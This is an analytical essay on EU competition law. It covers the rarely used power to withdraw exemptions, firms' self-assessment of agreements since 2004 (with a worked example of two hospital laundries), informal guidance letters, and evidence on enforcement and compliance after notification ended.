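### A withdrawal power that is seldom used

Brook reports that the European Commission has "hardly" used its power to withdraw an exemption. One of the few examples is the *Commission Decision of 23 December 1992* (1993), which withdrew the exemption for contracts that required shops to buy their ice cream only from the German manufacturer Langnese-Iglo. The company challenged the withdrawal, and the litigation took almost two and a half years. In June 1995, in *Langnese Iglo GmbH v Commission of the European Communities*, the Court of First Instance agreed that the contracts fell under the ban, even though shops could end them on six months' notice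 and they lasted only about two and a half years in practice.

Withdrawing an exemption is unattractive to an authority for two reasons. First, the authority has to prove the whole case, including that one of the four conditions is not met, whereas the firm normally has to prove that they are. Second, the authority gains little if it wins. Under the Commission's 2010 guidelines (since replaced), reproduced in legalguide.ie's *EU Competition Law*, a withdrawal took effect only for the future, so the firm kept what it had earned under the exemption.

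The rare use of withdrawal could also mean that the Commission drew its categories well and that few exempt agreements did harm. Nobody can tell which explanation is right, because firms do not have to report exempt agreements and the Commission may have missed an unknown number of harmful ones. The United Kingdom's version, *The Competition Act 1998 (Vertical Agreements Block Exemption) Order 2022* (2022), includes an obligation to provide information, which the EU regulation lacks. Such a duty would not make the case for withdrawal easier to prove, but it could help an authority find the agreements worth examining.

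### Exemptions with and without approval

Since the 2004 reform, every agreement that meets the four conditions has been lawful without a decision, so Brook's critics ask why a category of agreements that meet them anyway still needs a block exemption. One answer, illustrated by the espresso machine contract at 25%, is that the exemption spares the firms from proving the four conditions. It also binds national courts and authorities, whereas the Commission's guidelines bind only the Commission.

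Block exemptions do not depend on self-assessment either. EU governments still need the European Commission's approval before they grant many kinds of subsidy to firms. A separate regulation exempts specified categories of subsidy if they meet certain conditions. The Commission's *Review of the General Block Exemption Regulation* describes work under way in 2026 to cut red tape further while keeping the approval system for other subsidies. Regulators can thus exempt the kinds of cases they understand and keep requiring approval for the others for as long as they need to, as they did in competition law from 1967 until 2004.

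## Self-assessment since 2004 and its effect on legal certainty

An agreement that no block exemption covers has to meet the four conditions individually. Since Regulation 1/2003 took effect on 1 May 2004, firms have had to judge for themselves whether their agreements do so, and a court or authority may later disagree.

### What the regulation changed

Under Article 1 of the regulation, an agreement that meets the four conditions is valid from its first day. With this rule, the two glassmakers of 1963 could have enforced their contract during the five months before they notified it.

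National courts and competition authorities can now apply the whole of Article 101, including the exemption, so a manufacturer can no longer delay a shop's lawsuit by notifying its agreement to the Commission. Under Article 2, the manufacturer must prove that the agreement meets the four conditions for exemption, so a firm with a beneficial agreement may lose if its records are poor.

The exemption also lasts only as long as the facts support it. A firm with an individual exemption could plan around its expiry date. Under self-assessment, an agreement that was lawful when the firms signed it can become unlawful if a rival leaves the market, and the firms have to notice this themselves.

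### Assessing a shared laundry

Suppose two companies wash linen for hospitals in the same region. One has 25% of the market and the other 20%, and two rivals share the rest. The two companies want to close their old plants and build a joint one for €30 million, while still bidding against each other for hospital contracts. Each promises to wash linen only at the new plant for eight years, so that it has enough work to pay for itself.

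The block exemption for joint production applies only up to a combined market share of 20%, so the companies have to assess their agreement themselves. They can start from the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which European Sources Online describes as a framework for assessing the most common types of agreement.

Their lawyer first asks whether the plan restricts competition. Washing makes up most of what the companies spend, so once they share a plant their costs will be nearly the same and neither will have much room to undercut the other. Staff at the plant will also see how much linen each company sends, and could work out who is winning which contract. The lawyer concludes that the plan probably does restrict competition and turns to the four conditions.

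1. The plan has to bring a real improvement. The old plants wash a kilogram of linen for €1.50, and the engineers expect the new one to do it for €1.20.
2. Hospitals have to receive a fair share of that saving. They buy through tenders, and both rivals have spare capacity, so a company that kept the whole saving would probably lose contracts.
3. Each restriction has to be indispensable. The engineers calculate that either company could build a smaller plant alone and wash for €1.35, so only 15 of the 30 cents depend on working together. The bank wants its loan back in five years, which makes a promise of eight years hard to defend. The companies cut it to five.
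4. Enough competition has to remain. The two rivals hold 55% of the market and can take on more work.

The companies sign the revised contract and start building the same week. They keep a file with the lawyer's dated memorandum, the engineers' figures for both sizes of plant, recent tender results, the loan terms, and a rule barring sales staff from the plant's records. If an authority or a hospital challenges the plant four years later, the companies will have to prove their case largely from this file.

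Keeping a written self-assessment can also hurt a firm. Lugard and van Es, in-house competition lawyers at the electronics company Philips, pointed out in *Four Years of Self-Assessment under Regulation 1* (2008) that self-assessment depends on frank talks between a company's lawyers and its managers, but that the Commission can read the notes. The Court of First Instance had confirmed this in 2007 in a case about the chemicals company Akzo Nobel, holding that only advice from independent lawyers is confidential, and the Court of Justice upheld the ruling in 2010. If the laundries' own lawyer had written down doubts about the eight-year promise, an inspector could have copied the note. Firms therefore have a reason to discuss their doubts with outside lawyers and to keep a file that reads like a defence, which is less useful to an inspector who wants to know what the firm really thought.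 The law firm Linklaters was still asking for in-house lawyers' advice to be confidential after the Commission's evaluation of the system in 2024.

The laundries' legal certainty depends on how well they can predict an authority's answer, whether they can rely on their prediction if it is wrong, and whether every authority would give the same answer. The evidence differs for each.

### Predicting the answer

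Piergiovanni and D'Elia (2008), in *Self-Assessment of Agreements Under Article 81 EC*, drew on their practice at the law firm Cleary Gottlieb to describe which parts of such an assessment are hard. Working out whether an agreement restricts competition at all is complex but feasible, and quantifying the harm is harder. Firms can usually identify the savings they expect, but often find it very difficult to estimate how much of them will reach customers, and harder still to weigh that amount against the harm. Piergiovanni and D'Elia called the indispensability test "rather speculative" because it requires a firm to compare its agreement with others that it never made. The laundries' lawyer can establish the 15 cents with some confidence, but must judge how much lost competition it can justify, because no guideline specifies this.

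Lugard and van Es thought that important parts of the law were still unclear four years after the reform. The Commission had begun to rely more on economic analysis, and firms could not tell how much economic evidence would be enough. They gave the example of minimum resale prices, where a firm with a good argument could not tell whether it would succeed. Some lawyers argued that the Commission's 2004 guidelines on the four conditions allowed such prices in exceptional circumstances, but several of the Commission's past decisions had found them unnecessary for the benefits that firms claimed.

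Published decisions would normally settle such questions, but since 2004 nobody has been able to apply for an exemption. The European Commission (2009) reported that authorities now examine the four conditions mainly when a firm under investigation invokes them as a defence. They open most of those investigations because they suspect harm, so the resulting decisions mostly concern agreements that failed the conditions. A firm can learn from these decisions what to avoid, but not how much evidence is enough. Piergiovanni and D'Elia described how a firm that cannot predict the outcome tends to settle by promising to change its conduct, even where it might have won. The Commission then closes the case without ruling on the agreement, which leaves the next firm without a precedent.

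Competition lawyers disagree about why exemption decisions have nearly disappeared. The procedure may explain it, since an authority has little reason to spend months writing a decision that an agreement is lawful. A more worrying explanation is that the Commission has read the four conditions so narrowly that firms have stopped relying on them. Authorities may also be leaving beneficial agreements alone, in which case the exemption works well without producing decisions. The lack of decisions is consistent with all three explanations. Formal exemptions were also rare when firms could still apply for them. *Decentralization or the Law of Unintended Consequences* (Kinsella and Meier, 2008) reports that the Commission granted only a handful, and in the great majority of cases found that the agreement did not fall under the ban at all.

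Steppe, Devroe and colleagues (2024) ran the largest survey of lawyers' opinions on this for *Support Study for the Evaluation of Regulations 1/2003 and 773/2004*, which the Commission paid for. They asked whether formal decisions declaring an agreement lawful could help authorities apply the law uniformly. Of the 191 lawyers who answered, 135 said yes, 25 said no, and 31 said they could not tell because the Commission had never issued one. Forty-seven of the 135 asked for more clarity and guidance in general. Seven welcomed decisions about what firms may do, as opposed to what one lawyer called "guidance by fining".

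These answers show a demand for guidance, but it was easy to say yes, and the question did not ask whether self-assessment itself was failing. When the interviewers invited any other comments, only six people raised self-assessment as a problem. They said it was complex and risky where case law was lacking, above all for environmental projects, and twelve people said the lack of guidance made the uncertainty worse. The study drew on more than 200 interviews, so most of the lawyers did not criticise self-assessment at that point, and they had had nearly twenty years to get used to it.

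### Relying on the answer

A firm that has studied the law carefully and hired good lawyers may still be wrong, and it bears that risk itself. In Schenker (C-681/11, 2013), Austrian freight forwarders had agreed on tariffs for many years. A law firm had advised them that their arrangement was too small to be illegal under Austrian law, and the Austrian cartel court had recognised it as a minor cartel. The Court of Justice held that neither the advice nor the national decision protected them from a fine for breaking EU law. A firm is at fault if it must have known that its conduct restricted competition, even if it sincerely believed the conduct was lawful.

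The forwarders had agreed on prices, which few lawyers would consider legally uncertain. The laundries have a much better case, and an authority might well treat them more gently. But the Court stated the rule in general terms. Piergiovanni and D'Elia had proposed in 2008 that when a firm had assessed an agreement in good faith, the Commission should accept a promise to change it, or impose no fine or a symbolic one. The Commission's guidelines on fines allow a symbolic fine, but a firm has no right to one.

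The clearest loss of legal certainty since 2004 is protection from fines, which notification would have given the laundries. A legal opinion can now help them decide whether to build the plant, but they bear the risk of being wrong.

This is not true of contracts. Suppose one of the laundries wants to leave after three years and argues that its promise is void. Under the old system the other laundry would most likely have held only a comfort letter, and could not have relied on the court to enforce the promise. Today the court can enforce it if the agreement meets the four conditions. Some judges may assess those conditions badly. Piergiovanni and D'Elia wrote that national courts, with some exceptions, rarely had the expertise for complex economic assessments. Even so, a firm can now get a ruling that settles its contract.

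### The same answer from every authority

Central approval also kept the law uniform, which the regulation is meant to do by other means. A national authority must inform the Commission before it prohibits an agreement under Article 101, and the Commission can take over the case. National courts and authorities may not contradict a Commission decision on the same agreement. A member state also may not use its own competition law to ban an agreement that affects trade between member states if EU law allows it.

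Lugard and van Es found these safeguards imperfect and gave two examples of conflicting results. The Swedish and Dutch authorities had condemned a Visa payment-card rule that the Commission later accepted, and the French authority had approved a rebate system at the tyre maker Michelin that the Commission later found illegal. The examples are weaker than they look, because the Commission took both decisions in 2001, when notification was still in force, and the Michelin case concerned abuse of a dominant position, for which no exemption existed. They show that authorities also reached conflicting results under central approval.

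In 2015 the French, Italian and Swedish authorities let the hotel website Booking.com keep a clause that stopped hotels from charging less on their own websites, provided that Booking.com dropped a broader version. That December, the German authority banned the narrower clause. Hotels and websites in neighbouring countries therefore faced opposite rules under the same treaty article. Brook compared how the Commission, the EU courts and five national authorities had applied the exemption, and also found that their approaches diverged.

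Dealing with several authorities is expensive, even when they agree in the end. Kinsella and Meier, lawyers at Sidley Austin, reported that national authorities handled 95% of the cases under investigation in the European network in the first nine months of 2008, up from about two-thirds in 2004. A company that could once have shown an EU-wide exemption, or at least a comfort letter, now had to explain the same practice several times, in several languages, to officials with different priorities. Four of the lawyers interviewed by Steppe and colleagues suggested letting national authorities put questions to the Court of Justice, as national courts already can. That would help only after a case had started, because a firm planning an agreement would still have nobody to ask.

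### What replaced approval

The Commission knew that firms were losing legal certainty. In a case that the Court of First Instance decided in 2006, the telephone company O2 challenged an exemption that the Commission had granted it in Germany under the old rules, because it objected to the exemption's limits. According to Piergiovanni and D'Elia, the Commission replied that O2 had no interest in winning, because the exemption bound national courts and authorities and gave the company a certainty that the new regulation could not replace.

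Article 10 of the regulation contains a possible substitute. It allows the Commission to formally declare that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement, either because the agreement does not restrict competition or because it meets the four conditions. Firms cannot apply for a declaration. The Commission acts on its own initiative where the public interest requires it, and the preamble limits the power to exceptional cases. Steppe and colleagues understood in 2024 that the Commission had never used the power.

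The other substitute is informal guidance. A 2004 Commission notice let firms request a guidance letter on a new question. As far as Piergiovanni and D'Elia knew, the Commission had not published one by October 2008. Lugard and van Es explained that firms might not want to ask because the Commission could open proceedings on the facts they disclosed, use the information against them later, and pass it on to national authorities. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The revised informal guidance regime brings little to the table if any* (2022) described the letters as an "all-loss, no-gain" proposition because a firm had to meet several criteria to get a document that was not binding on anyone.

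| Source of assurance | Can a firm ask for it? | Protection from Commission fines | Effect on national courts and authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual exemption (until 2004) | Yes, by notifying | Yes, while it lasts | Binding |
| Block exemption | No request needed | Yes, while the agreement qualifies | Binding |
| Article 10 declaration | No | Yes, on the facts it covers | Binding |
| Guidance letter | Yes, but the Commission may decline | In principle, for a firm that relies on it in good faith | They may take it into account |
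| Lawyer's opinion | Yes | No | None |

During the pandemic, the Commission departed from its habit of not giving companies guidance. Drug makers needed to coordinate in ways that would normally look suspicious, and on 8 April 2020 the Commission sent a comfort letter to Medicines for Europe, an association of pharmaceutical manufacturers, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *European Commission changes its policy on providing guidance* (2022) mentions a couple of such letters and links them to the Commission's later change of policy. The Commission could evidently answer quickly when it thought a matter was urgent enough.

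The European Commission's *Commission Notice on informal guidance relating to novel or unresolved questions* (2022) replaced the 2004 notice in October 2022. A request for guidance must raise a question that existing law and guidance do not clearly answer, and a public answer must be useful, for example because the agreement involves large investments, serves an EU priority or resembles what many other firms are doing. A firm may ask before it carries out the agreement if its plans are far enough advanced, and it must send its own assessment with the request. The Commission publishes its guidance letters so other firms can use them.

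The laundries might qualify on the size of their investment, but probably not on novelty, since joint production is one of the oldest forms of cooperation. If they did receive a letter, the Commission would in principle not fine them for relying on it in good faith, but it could still reopen the case without first withdrawing the letter. If they withdrew their request, the Commission could keep what they had sent and use it to start an investigation. The notice states that it cannot bring back a system inconsistent with self-assessment, and these terms discourage firms from requesting a letter as a routine precaution, though they may also discourage the firms with the most difficult questions.

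The Commission issued the first letters under the new notice on 9 July 2025. One went to APM Terminals, a port operator in the Maersk group, which wanted to join other operators in buying battery-electric vehicles for moving containers and setting minimum technical specifications for them. Most container-moving vehicles in European ports run on diesel, according to the Commission's announcement, reproduced in CDE Almería's *Commission issues guidance on sustainability deal to cut CO₂ emissions*. The other letter concerned carmakers that wanted to negotiate together for licences to patented technology. Hirst and Crofts (2025), in *Auto-sector licensing, port operators get EU guidance in first ‘comfort letters’*, name BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen among the companies that benefited.

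Freshfields' *European Commission gives informal guidance on port equipment sustainability agreement* calls these letters the first formal use of the notice, which had existed for 21 years in its original or revised form. Comfort letters had been routine before 2004. According to Industrial News' *European Commission issues guidance on joint purchasing and technical specifications*, APM Terminals asked for guidance in December 2024, waited about seven months, and received guidance that is valid for five years and only within the European Economic Area. That wait is short compared with many of the old notifications, but the Commission had hardly any other requests. De Brauw (2025), a Dutch law firm, observed that companies seemed to have submitted no sustainability projects for almost three years after the revision.

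The number of requests may be low because most firms can manage without guidance, as the Commission believes, or because the terms put off firms that need it. The notice at least partly supports the second explanation, because a firm permanently gives up information in return for limited protection. In the survey by Steppe and colleagues, 13 of the 135 lawyers who saw promise in formal declarations also said they would welcome more individual guidance letters, so there is some unmet demand among people who know the procedure well.

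### Whether firms held back

The Commission has always judged the reform a success. After five years it called the change "remarkably smooth in practice". Its 2024 staff evaluation, as summarised in Steptoe's *Regulation 1/2003*, concluded that ending notification had significantly reduced costs for the Commission and businesses, and that firms and their advisers had adapted well. The Commission was assessing its own reform in both cases, although the 2024 evaluation also drew on a public consultation and the lawyers' interviews.

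Practitioners doubted in 2008 that firms had saved money. Piergiovanni and D'Elia pointed out that a difficult self-assessment requires much the same data as a notification, takes up managers' time and often needs outside lawyers and economists. Kinsella and Meier added that firms were losing the means to avoid mistakes just as fines and private lawsuits were making those mistakes more expensive. Neither article gives figures. The saving seems obvious for a simple agreement, because the firm no longer fills in a form or waits for a letter, but a complex agreement may well cost as much as before.

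The more serious complaint is that firms abandon useful agreements for fear of misjudging them. Piergiovanni and D'Elia argued that where lawyers cannot give clear advice, the decision depends on how much risk a company will accept, so a bold company goes ahead with an agreement that may be harmful, while a cautious one drops an agreement that would have helped its customers. Kinsella and Meier feared a similar effect on innovation. In the 2024 study, 14 of the 135 lawyers who favoured formal declarations wanted them for new issues such as environmental cooperation, where a lack of guidance might deter valuable projects.

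Nobody has measured this effect, and it would be hard to measure because an agreement that a company drops after meeting its lawyers leaves no public record, and a company may blame competition law for a project it would have dropped anyway. All the evidence comes from competition lawyers, who see the doubtful cases and seldom hear about contracts that managers sign without asking them. The APM Terminals request shows that at least one company with a plausible environmental project thought it worthwhile to disclose its plans and wait for an answer.

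The Commission and its critics are to some extent discussing different agreements. The Commission maintains that firms can reliably assess their own agreements "in the vast majority of cases". Piergiovanni and D'Elia did not dispute this in 2008. They wrote that the system had worked relatively well and that the guidelines and block exemptions were generally satisfactory. They limited their criticism to complex agreements that no block exemption covers. Lugard and van Es also thought the new system more efficient and rational than the old one. Self-assessment seems to work well where firms can rely on settled rules, and poorly for new kinds of cooperation between large competitors. Such agreements are a small share of the total, but they can involve the largest investments and affect the most customers.

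Kinsella and Meier proposed keeping a limited notification system for new questions, with published rulings. They noted that the Commission had received only about 200 notifications a year in the 1990s and fewer than 100 a year after 2000, which a well-run department could have handled. The Commission would presumably answer, as it did in 1999, that a quick and reliable procedure attracts more applicants. Both arguments could be right, since notifications fell while the procedure was slow and seldom ended in a binding decision.

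Notification is unlikely to return. In July 2025, the Commission opened a consultation on revising the regulation, and Noerr's *Reform of Regulation 1/2003* (2026) reports that 73 companies, law firms, associations and others took part. Steptoe thinks the most likely changes concern complaints, access to files, requests for information and urgent measures.

Ending notification deprived the Commission of information, and this loss grows with time. Kinsella and Meier reported that Commission officials had privately told lawyers how much they missed the notifications as a source of information, particularly about new technologies and online services. Notified contracts had informed the Commission's first block exemptions, but it now has to learn about new kinds of agreement from complaints, market studies and its own investigations. It may therefore know least about the cases in which firms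 most need guidance.

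## Enforcement capacity and compliance after notification ended

The Commission gave up notifications largely so that its officials could pursue secret cartels. Whether this worked depends on whether one measures capacity, enforcement or compliance. Capacity is the staff, legal powers and information an authority can use. Enforcement is what the authority does with them, such as opening investigations, prohibiting agreements and imposing fines. Compliance is whether firms obey the law, including firms that no authority ever examines. An authority that gains capacity may use it on fewer, larger cases, and fines can rise whether firms' behaviour is getting better or worse.

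Most of the evidence on enforcement comes from Steppe and colleagues, who classified the decisions the Commission and national authorities adopted under Articles 101 and 102 between May 2004 and December 2022. (Article 102 prohibits firms from abusing a dominant position.) They also asked a standard set of questions to 251 lawyers, 226 of them in the EU and the rest in Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States. Apart from a group of 50 in Brussels, they aimed for three lawyers in private practice for every in-house lawyer. The Commission's competition department agreed the questions, approved the list of lawyers and commented on drafts, which matters little for the count of decisions but more for the lawyers' opinions.

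### Decisions before and after 2004

The Commission adopted 121 decisions prohibiting an agreement or an abuse between 1988 and 2003, the last 16 full years of notification, and 127 between 2007 and 2022, also 16 years. Steppe and colleagues compared only prohibitions, because exemptions and other decisions tied to notification have no counterpart today. If notifications had taken up about half of the Commission's effort, one might have expected an increase of more than six decisions.

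Counting decisions gives a case against two local firms the same weight as one against a worldwide cartel. Since 2004, prohibition decisions have been addressed to nine companies on average, and those adopted under the ordinary procedure have averaged 159 pages. According to the Commission's press release on its 2024 evaluation, reproduced in riskcompliance.biz's *Commission publishes findings of evaluation of EU antitrust enforcement framework* (2024), investigations used to be much smaller. The same number of decisions may therefore represent more work than before.

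The result also depends on the years one compares. The Commission adopted 18 prohibitions in the five years from 1993 to 1997, but 36 in the three years from 2001 to 2003. That is 12 a year, well above the average of about eight a year since 2007. The sharpest rise therefore came while firms could still notify. But firms were notifying far fewer agreements by then, so the rise doesn't prove that notification was harmless. Some of the benefit of ending the system may have arrived before it formally ended.

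The Commission reports that from May 2004 to August 2024 it adopted 225 decisions that found an infringement or accepted promises to change. It imposed fines totaling more than €42 billion, of which the EU courts have upheld about €37 billion. The Commission and the national authorities together adopted more than 1,650 decisions, over 85% of which came from the national authorities.

These figures are substantial, but we can learn little about notification from them. A few very large fines can make up most of the total, and some of the largest cases concerned abuse of dominance, for which no exemption was ever available. The share of fines upheld in court is more informative and suggests that most rested on sound cases, although judgments can come years after the decisions.

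### What else changed

Regulation 1/2003 made several changes on the same day. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2009)206* (2009) lists stronger investigative tools and a network of national authorities alongside the end of notification. Ten countries also joined the Union on 1 May 2004, the day the regulation took effect. A before-and-after comparison therefore measures the combined effect of all these changes, along with others that had started earlier.

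Leniency is the most important of the earlier changes. A leniency programme cancels or reduces the fine of a cartel member that confesses and supplies evidence. The Commission introduced its programme in 1996 and made it more generous in 2002, both times while notification was still in force. Of the 112 cartel decisions since 2004 that Steppe and colleagues counted, 91 began with a leniency application and 21 with the Commission's own inquiries. Four out of five therefore came from a source of evidence unrelated to the end of notification.

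Officials still have to test a leniency applicant's confession, search the offices of the other cartel members and write a decision that will survive an appeal. The end of notification may have freed some of the time needed to follow the leads that leniency produced, but how much is uncertain. If Kinsella and Meier are right that a well-run department could have handled the few notifications still arriving, abolishing notification in 2004 freed less time than the Commission's figures from the 1990s suggest.

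The new investigative powers probably contributed less than leniency to cartel cases. Commission officials could now seal rooms during an inspection, search private homes and interview people who agreed to talk. A little over two-thirds of the lawyers considered inspections effective, but the Commission had been able to inspect business premises since 1962. Fewer lawyers considered interviews effective (44%, against 26% who did not), partly because nobody has to answer.

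Another new power had a more visible effect outside cartel cases. The Commission can now make a firm's promises legally binding instead of proving an infringement, and it did so in 52 of the 215 decisions that Steppe and colleagues counted up to 2022. The Commission could also have been given this power under the old system.

The growth of national enforcement is harder to assess. Between 2007 and 2022, national authorities, including those of the United Kingdom until it left, adopted 931 prohibitions under the two articles. Adding these to the Commission's 127 makes enforcement of EU law look many times stronger than before, partly because the regulation obliges a national authority to apply EU law whenever it applies its own competition law to an agreement that may affect trade between member states. For example, if the French authority had fined a group of cement makers under French law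 alone in 1999, the same case in 2009 would also have counted as a decision under Article 101.

Some of the apparent growth must therefore be relabelling. Of 2,707 national prohibition and commitment decisions since 2004, excluding British ones, 1,140 applied both national and EU law, and only 191 applied EU law alone. Without a count of purely national decisions before 2004, nobody can tell how many of the 1,140 would have been made anyway.

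The rest of the growth came from ending the Commission's monopoly over exemptions, which was a separate change from ending notification. The German proposal of 1998 would have let national authorities grant exemptions as well, while still requiring firms to apply for them. National authorities might have become more active under that system too, though they would have had their own notifications to process.

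Enlargement brought in new markets, more firms and more competition authorities, and gave the Commission more territory to supervise, so the number of decisions should have increased even if the rules had stayed the same. A fair comparison would relate decisions to the number of officials, but Steppe and colleagues counted only decisions. A steady number of prohibitions would be disappointing if the Commission's cartel staff had doubled since 1998, but would look better if it had stayed the same, given the size of modern cases. Fifteen of the 169 lawyers who discussed the length of investigations said that the Commission needed more resources.

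An ideal test would compare countries that kept notification with similar countries that dropped it. Greece kept a national duty to notify some agreements, but it is a poor substitute. Firms had notified the Commission mainly to get an exemption from the EU ban, which a Greek filing could not provide. One country's record would also reflect its own competition authority, courts and economy.

The Commission prohibited agreements at roughly the same rate after notification ended, so it did not need the notification system to enforce on that scale. There is no comparable evidence that abolishing the system caused the Commission to catch more cartels.

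### Whether firms obeyed

The number of decisions is a very poor measure of compliance, because it depends both on how many firms break the law and on how many of those the authority catches. Suppose 200 cartels are active and the authority catches one in 20, which leads to ten decisions. If fear of fines then halves the number of cartels while better methods double the detection rate, the authority still adopts ten decisions. It also adopts ten if the number of cartels instead doubles to 400 and it catches only one in 40. The nearly level figures of 121 and 127 are consistent with any of these cases.

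Leniency does not solve the problem, because a cartel member is most likely to confess when it expects discovery or fears that another member will confess first. Members of a stable cartel who trust one another have little reason to come forward. The cartels that authorities know about may therefore differ systematically from the ones they have missed.

Cartels are also poor evidence of the effects of self-assessment, because firms that secretly fix prices know that the agreement is illegal and hope that nobody finds out. Self-assessment works if firms whose agreements might be lawful, like the two laundries, usually judge correctly whether those agreements meet the four conditions for exemption.

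There is little evidence on how well firms complied after notification ended. From May 2004 to the end of 2022, the European Commission adopted 57 non-cartel decisions under Article 101, about three a year. This may mean that firms judge their agreements well, or that the Commission seldom looks at them. To find out which, an authority would have to draw a random sample of agreements that nobody had complained about and check how many complied with Article 101. The Commission's decisions cannot replace such a sample because it did not choose its cases at random.

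The interviews cannot fill this gap either. Steppe and colleagues approached more than 380 lawyers from a list agreed with the Commission and interviewed about two-thirds of that number. They tried to balance the sample by country size and by how active each national authority was, which is sensible for collecting professional opinion. But nearly all of these lawyers had handled competition proceedings, so the interviews could hardly reflect the experience of a small manufacturer that had never consulted a competition lawyer. Members of an undiscovered cartel would not have described it either.

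The interviewers also did not ask how often firms break the law. One of their main questions was whether the regulation had led to uniform, coherent and effective application of the rules, and 168 of the 223 who answered were positive. Lawyers employed by companies were noticeably less satisfied, with 11 of 48 answering negatively, compared with 8 of 175 in private practice. The company group is small, but its members work for the firms that bear the cost of the rules, while lawyers in private practice earn fees from advising on them.

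Twenty-five national authorities gave their views separately, in a confidential survey. The European Commission's *Summary report of NCA feedback on the evaluation of Regulations 1/2003* (2024) sets out their main points regardless of how many authorities made each one, so it can show what problems officials see but not how common those problems are.

The Commission also estimates that its interventions saved customers between €50 billion and €87 billion from 2012 to 2021. Savings are closer than fines to what the public cares about, since a large fine is of little use to someone who still pays an inflated price. But any such estimate requires a guess about how much higher prices would have been without the intervention, and for how long. It covers the agreements and abuses that the Commission stopped, so it does not measure how many others continued.

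### Finding cases without notifications

Since 2004, the Commission has had to find cases without companies notifying it of their contracts. Steppe and colleagues traced how each of the 215 decisions up to 2022 began.

| How the investigation began | Prohibitions | Decisions accepting promises | Average years to a prohibition | Average years to accepted promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the Commission's own initiative, including after an informal complaint | 55 | 39 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
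| After a leniency application | 91 | 0 | 4.5 | None |
| After a formal complaint | 17 | 13 | 6.8 | 4.3 |

Own-initiative cases account for 44% of these decisions, compared with 13% of new cases between 1988 and 1998. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the first covers completed decisions and the second covers new files, most of which never reached a formal decision. An increase is still plausible, since the Commission had to choose more of its own cases once notifications ended.

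Formal complaints are a weaker replacement for notification than they might seem. They led to only 30 decisions in almost 19 years, and half of the prohibitions that followed a complaint took more than seven years. Competitors and customers also have to know about an agreement and be harmed by it before they can complain, whereas the Commission could receive a notified agreement before they knew about it or were harmed.

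The sector inquiry is the closest substitute for the knowledge of markets that the Commission lost. If trade patterns, rigid prices or other signs suggest that competition in an industry is not working, the Commission can question the whole industry without suspecting a particular firm. Under the new regulation, it has examined gas and electricity, retail banking, business insurance, medicines, online trade, internet-connected consumer devices and sports broadcasts on mobile phones.

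Of the 215 decisions, 16 followed up on one of these inquiries: two on energy, three on medicines and 11 on online trade. That count may be too high, because the Commission described six of the online investigations as formally independent of the inquiry, although they followed up on some of the issues it had raised. Those six cases, all decided on 20 January 2021, involved the games platform Valve and five video game publishers.

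The inquiries differed greatly in how soon they led to decisions. The first energy decision came less than two years after the Commission's report on that sector. The last medicines decision, which concerned the drug company Cephalon, came more than 11 years after the medicines report. By then, an agreement of the kind the inquiry had uncovered could have run its full term.

The lawyers were divided on how useful the inquiries were. Of 206 who gave a view, 107 considered them effective for uncovering infringements, and about a third valued them for collecting information and understanding a market. They were much more critical of the inquiries' efficiency, with 50 of the 133 who answered calling them inefficient and only 34 calling them efficient without reservation. An inquiry takes a lot of time at firms that may have done nothing wrong, and it may end without a clear finding.

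Many national authorities run their own inquiries. They adopted 119 decisions after such inquiries between 2004 and 2022, about a quarter of them under EU law. Practice varies widely, with Poland reporting 122 inquiries and Belgium one, though the countries did not all count the same activities.

Notification gave the Commission a thin but continuous supply of contracts from every industry, chosen by firms that hoped for approval. A sector inquiry gives it detailed knowledge of one industry every few years, including about firms that would never have filed. Inquiries are better for examining a problem that officials already suspect, but notification was better for finding new kinds of contracts they had not thought to look for.

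The European Parliament urged the Commission to study how a proposed "new competition tool" could complement sector inquiries, according to a European Commission (2025) document on Parliament's resolution. Parliament also asked the Commission to look into how long investigations take.

### Slow investigations

When firms no longer need prior approval, the authority has to catch harmful agreements through later checks, so it matters a good deal how soon those checks lead to a decision. The Commission has taken an average of 4.5 years to reach a decision, counted from its first investigative step or from a formal complaint if that came earlier. Half of the decisions took less than four years, so some very long cases raise the average. These figures exclude appeals, and 60% of the prohibitions were challenged in court.

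The market may have changed completely by the time a decision arrives. Paul, Weiss' *The European Commission Focuses on Speed and Efficiency* (2025) warns that long proceedings can make enforcement obsolete in digital markets, and cites the Google Shopping case, which took more than seven years. Some of the lawyers Steppe and colleagues interviewed made the same point about Microsoft. Of the 169 who commented on the length of proceedings, 111 found them longer than they would like, and only ten found them appropriate.

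A firm under investigation today risks a fine for the whole period, unlike a firm waiting for an answer to its notification under the old system. That gives it a reason to stop early, but customers are no better protected if it carries on.

Since 2008, the Commission has reduced fines by 10% for cartel members that admit their part and settle, in an attempt to save time. It reached 40 decisions this way up to 2022. A settlement decision averages 31 pages, about a fifth of the length of an ordinary prohibition, but the investigations were only slightly shorter, at 4.3 years compared with 4.8 for ordinary prohibitions under Article 101.

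The Commission can also order a firm to stop while an investigation continues. By the end of 2022, it had done so only once under the regulation, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019, while national authorities had done so at least 51 times. In a separate report adopted alongside its evaluation, the Commission found that the national authorities that use such orders more often tend to have lighter procedures, and sometimes a lower legal threshold. The Commission's own rules may make these orders too cumbersome for urgent cases.

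Digital records have added to the delay. Firms under investigation have a right to see the evidence, but someone must first remove other companies' secrets from it. This was manageable when the evidence fitted into a few boxes of paper, but it now burdens the firms, those who supplied the information and the Commission.

### The revision of the regulation

The European Commission began evaluating the regulation in March 2022, published its findings in September 2024 and opened a consultation on changes on 10 July 2025. Its *EU Antitrust procedural rules* (2025) gives two main reasons for revising the regulation: the investigative tools date from a time of paper files, and the experience of enforcing the rules alongside national authorities, though "overwhelmingly positive", leaves room for improvement. In its call for evidence, the European Commission (2025) also aimed to reduce administrative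 burdens where this would not weaken enforcement.

The second reason has since gained political weight. Bonini (2026) reported in *Competition* that Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, said in February 2026 that the Commission wanted to address the risk of fragmented enforcement for the sake of European competitiveness. The Commission planned to keep analysing its options until September. Moving decisions back towards Brussels would reverse part of what the regulation did in 2004, but it would not bring back notification. It could also lengthen the queue at the Commission unless staff or procedures changed too.

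MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025) summarises a timetable that the Commission presented in November 2025. The Commission planned to publish its proposal in the third quarter of 2026 and send it to the European Parliament late that year, with agreement among the member states to follow in 2027 or later. Parliament only has to be consulted, because the treaty leaves the final decision to the member states in the Council. Even on that schedule, new rules will be adopted at least five years after the evaluation began.

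## When checking beforehand is better than checking afterwards

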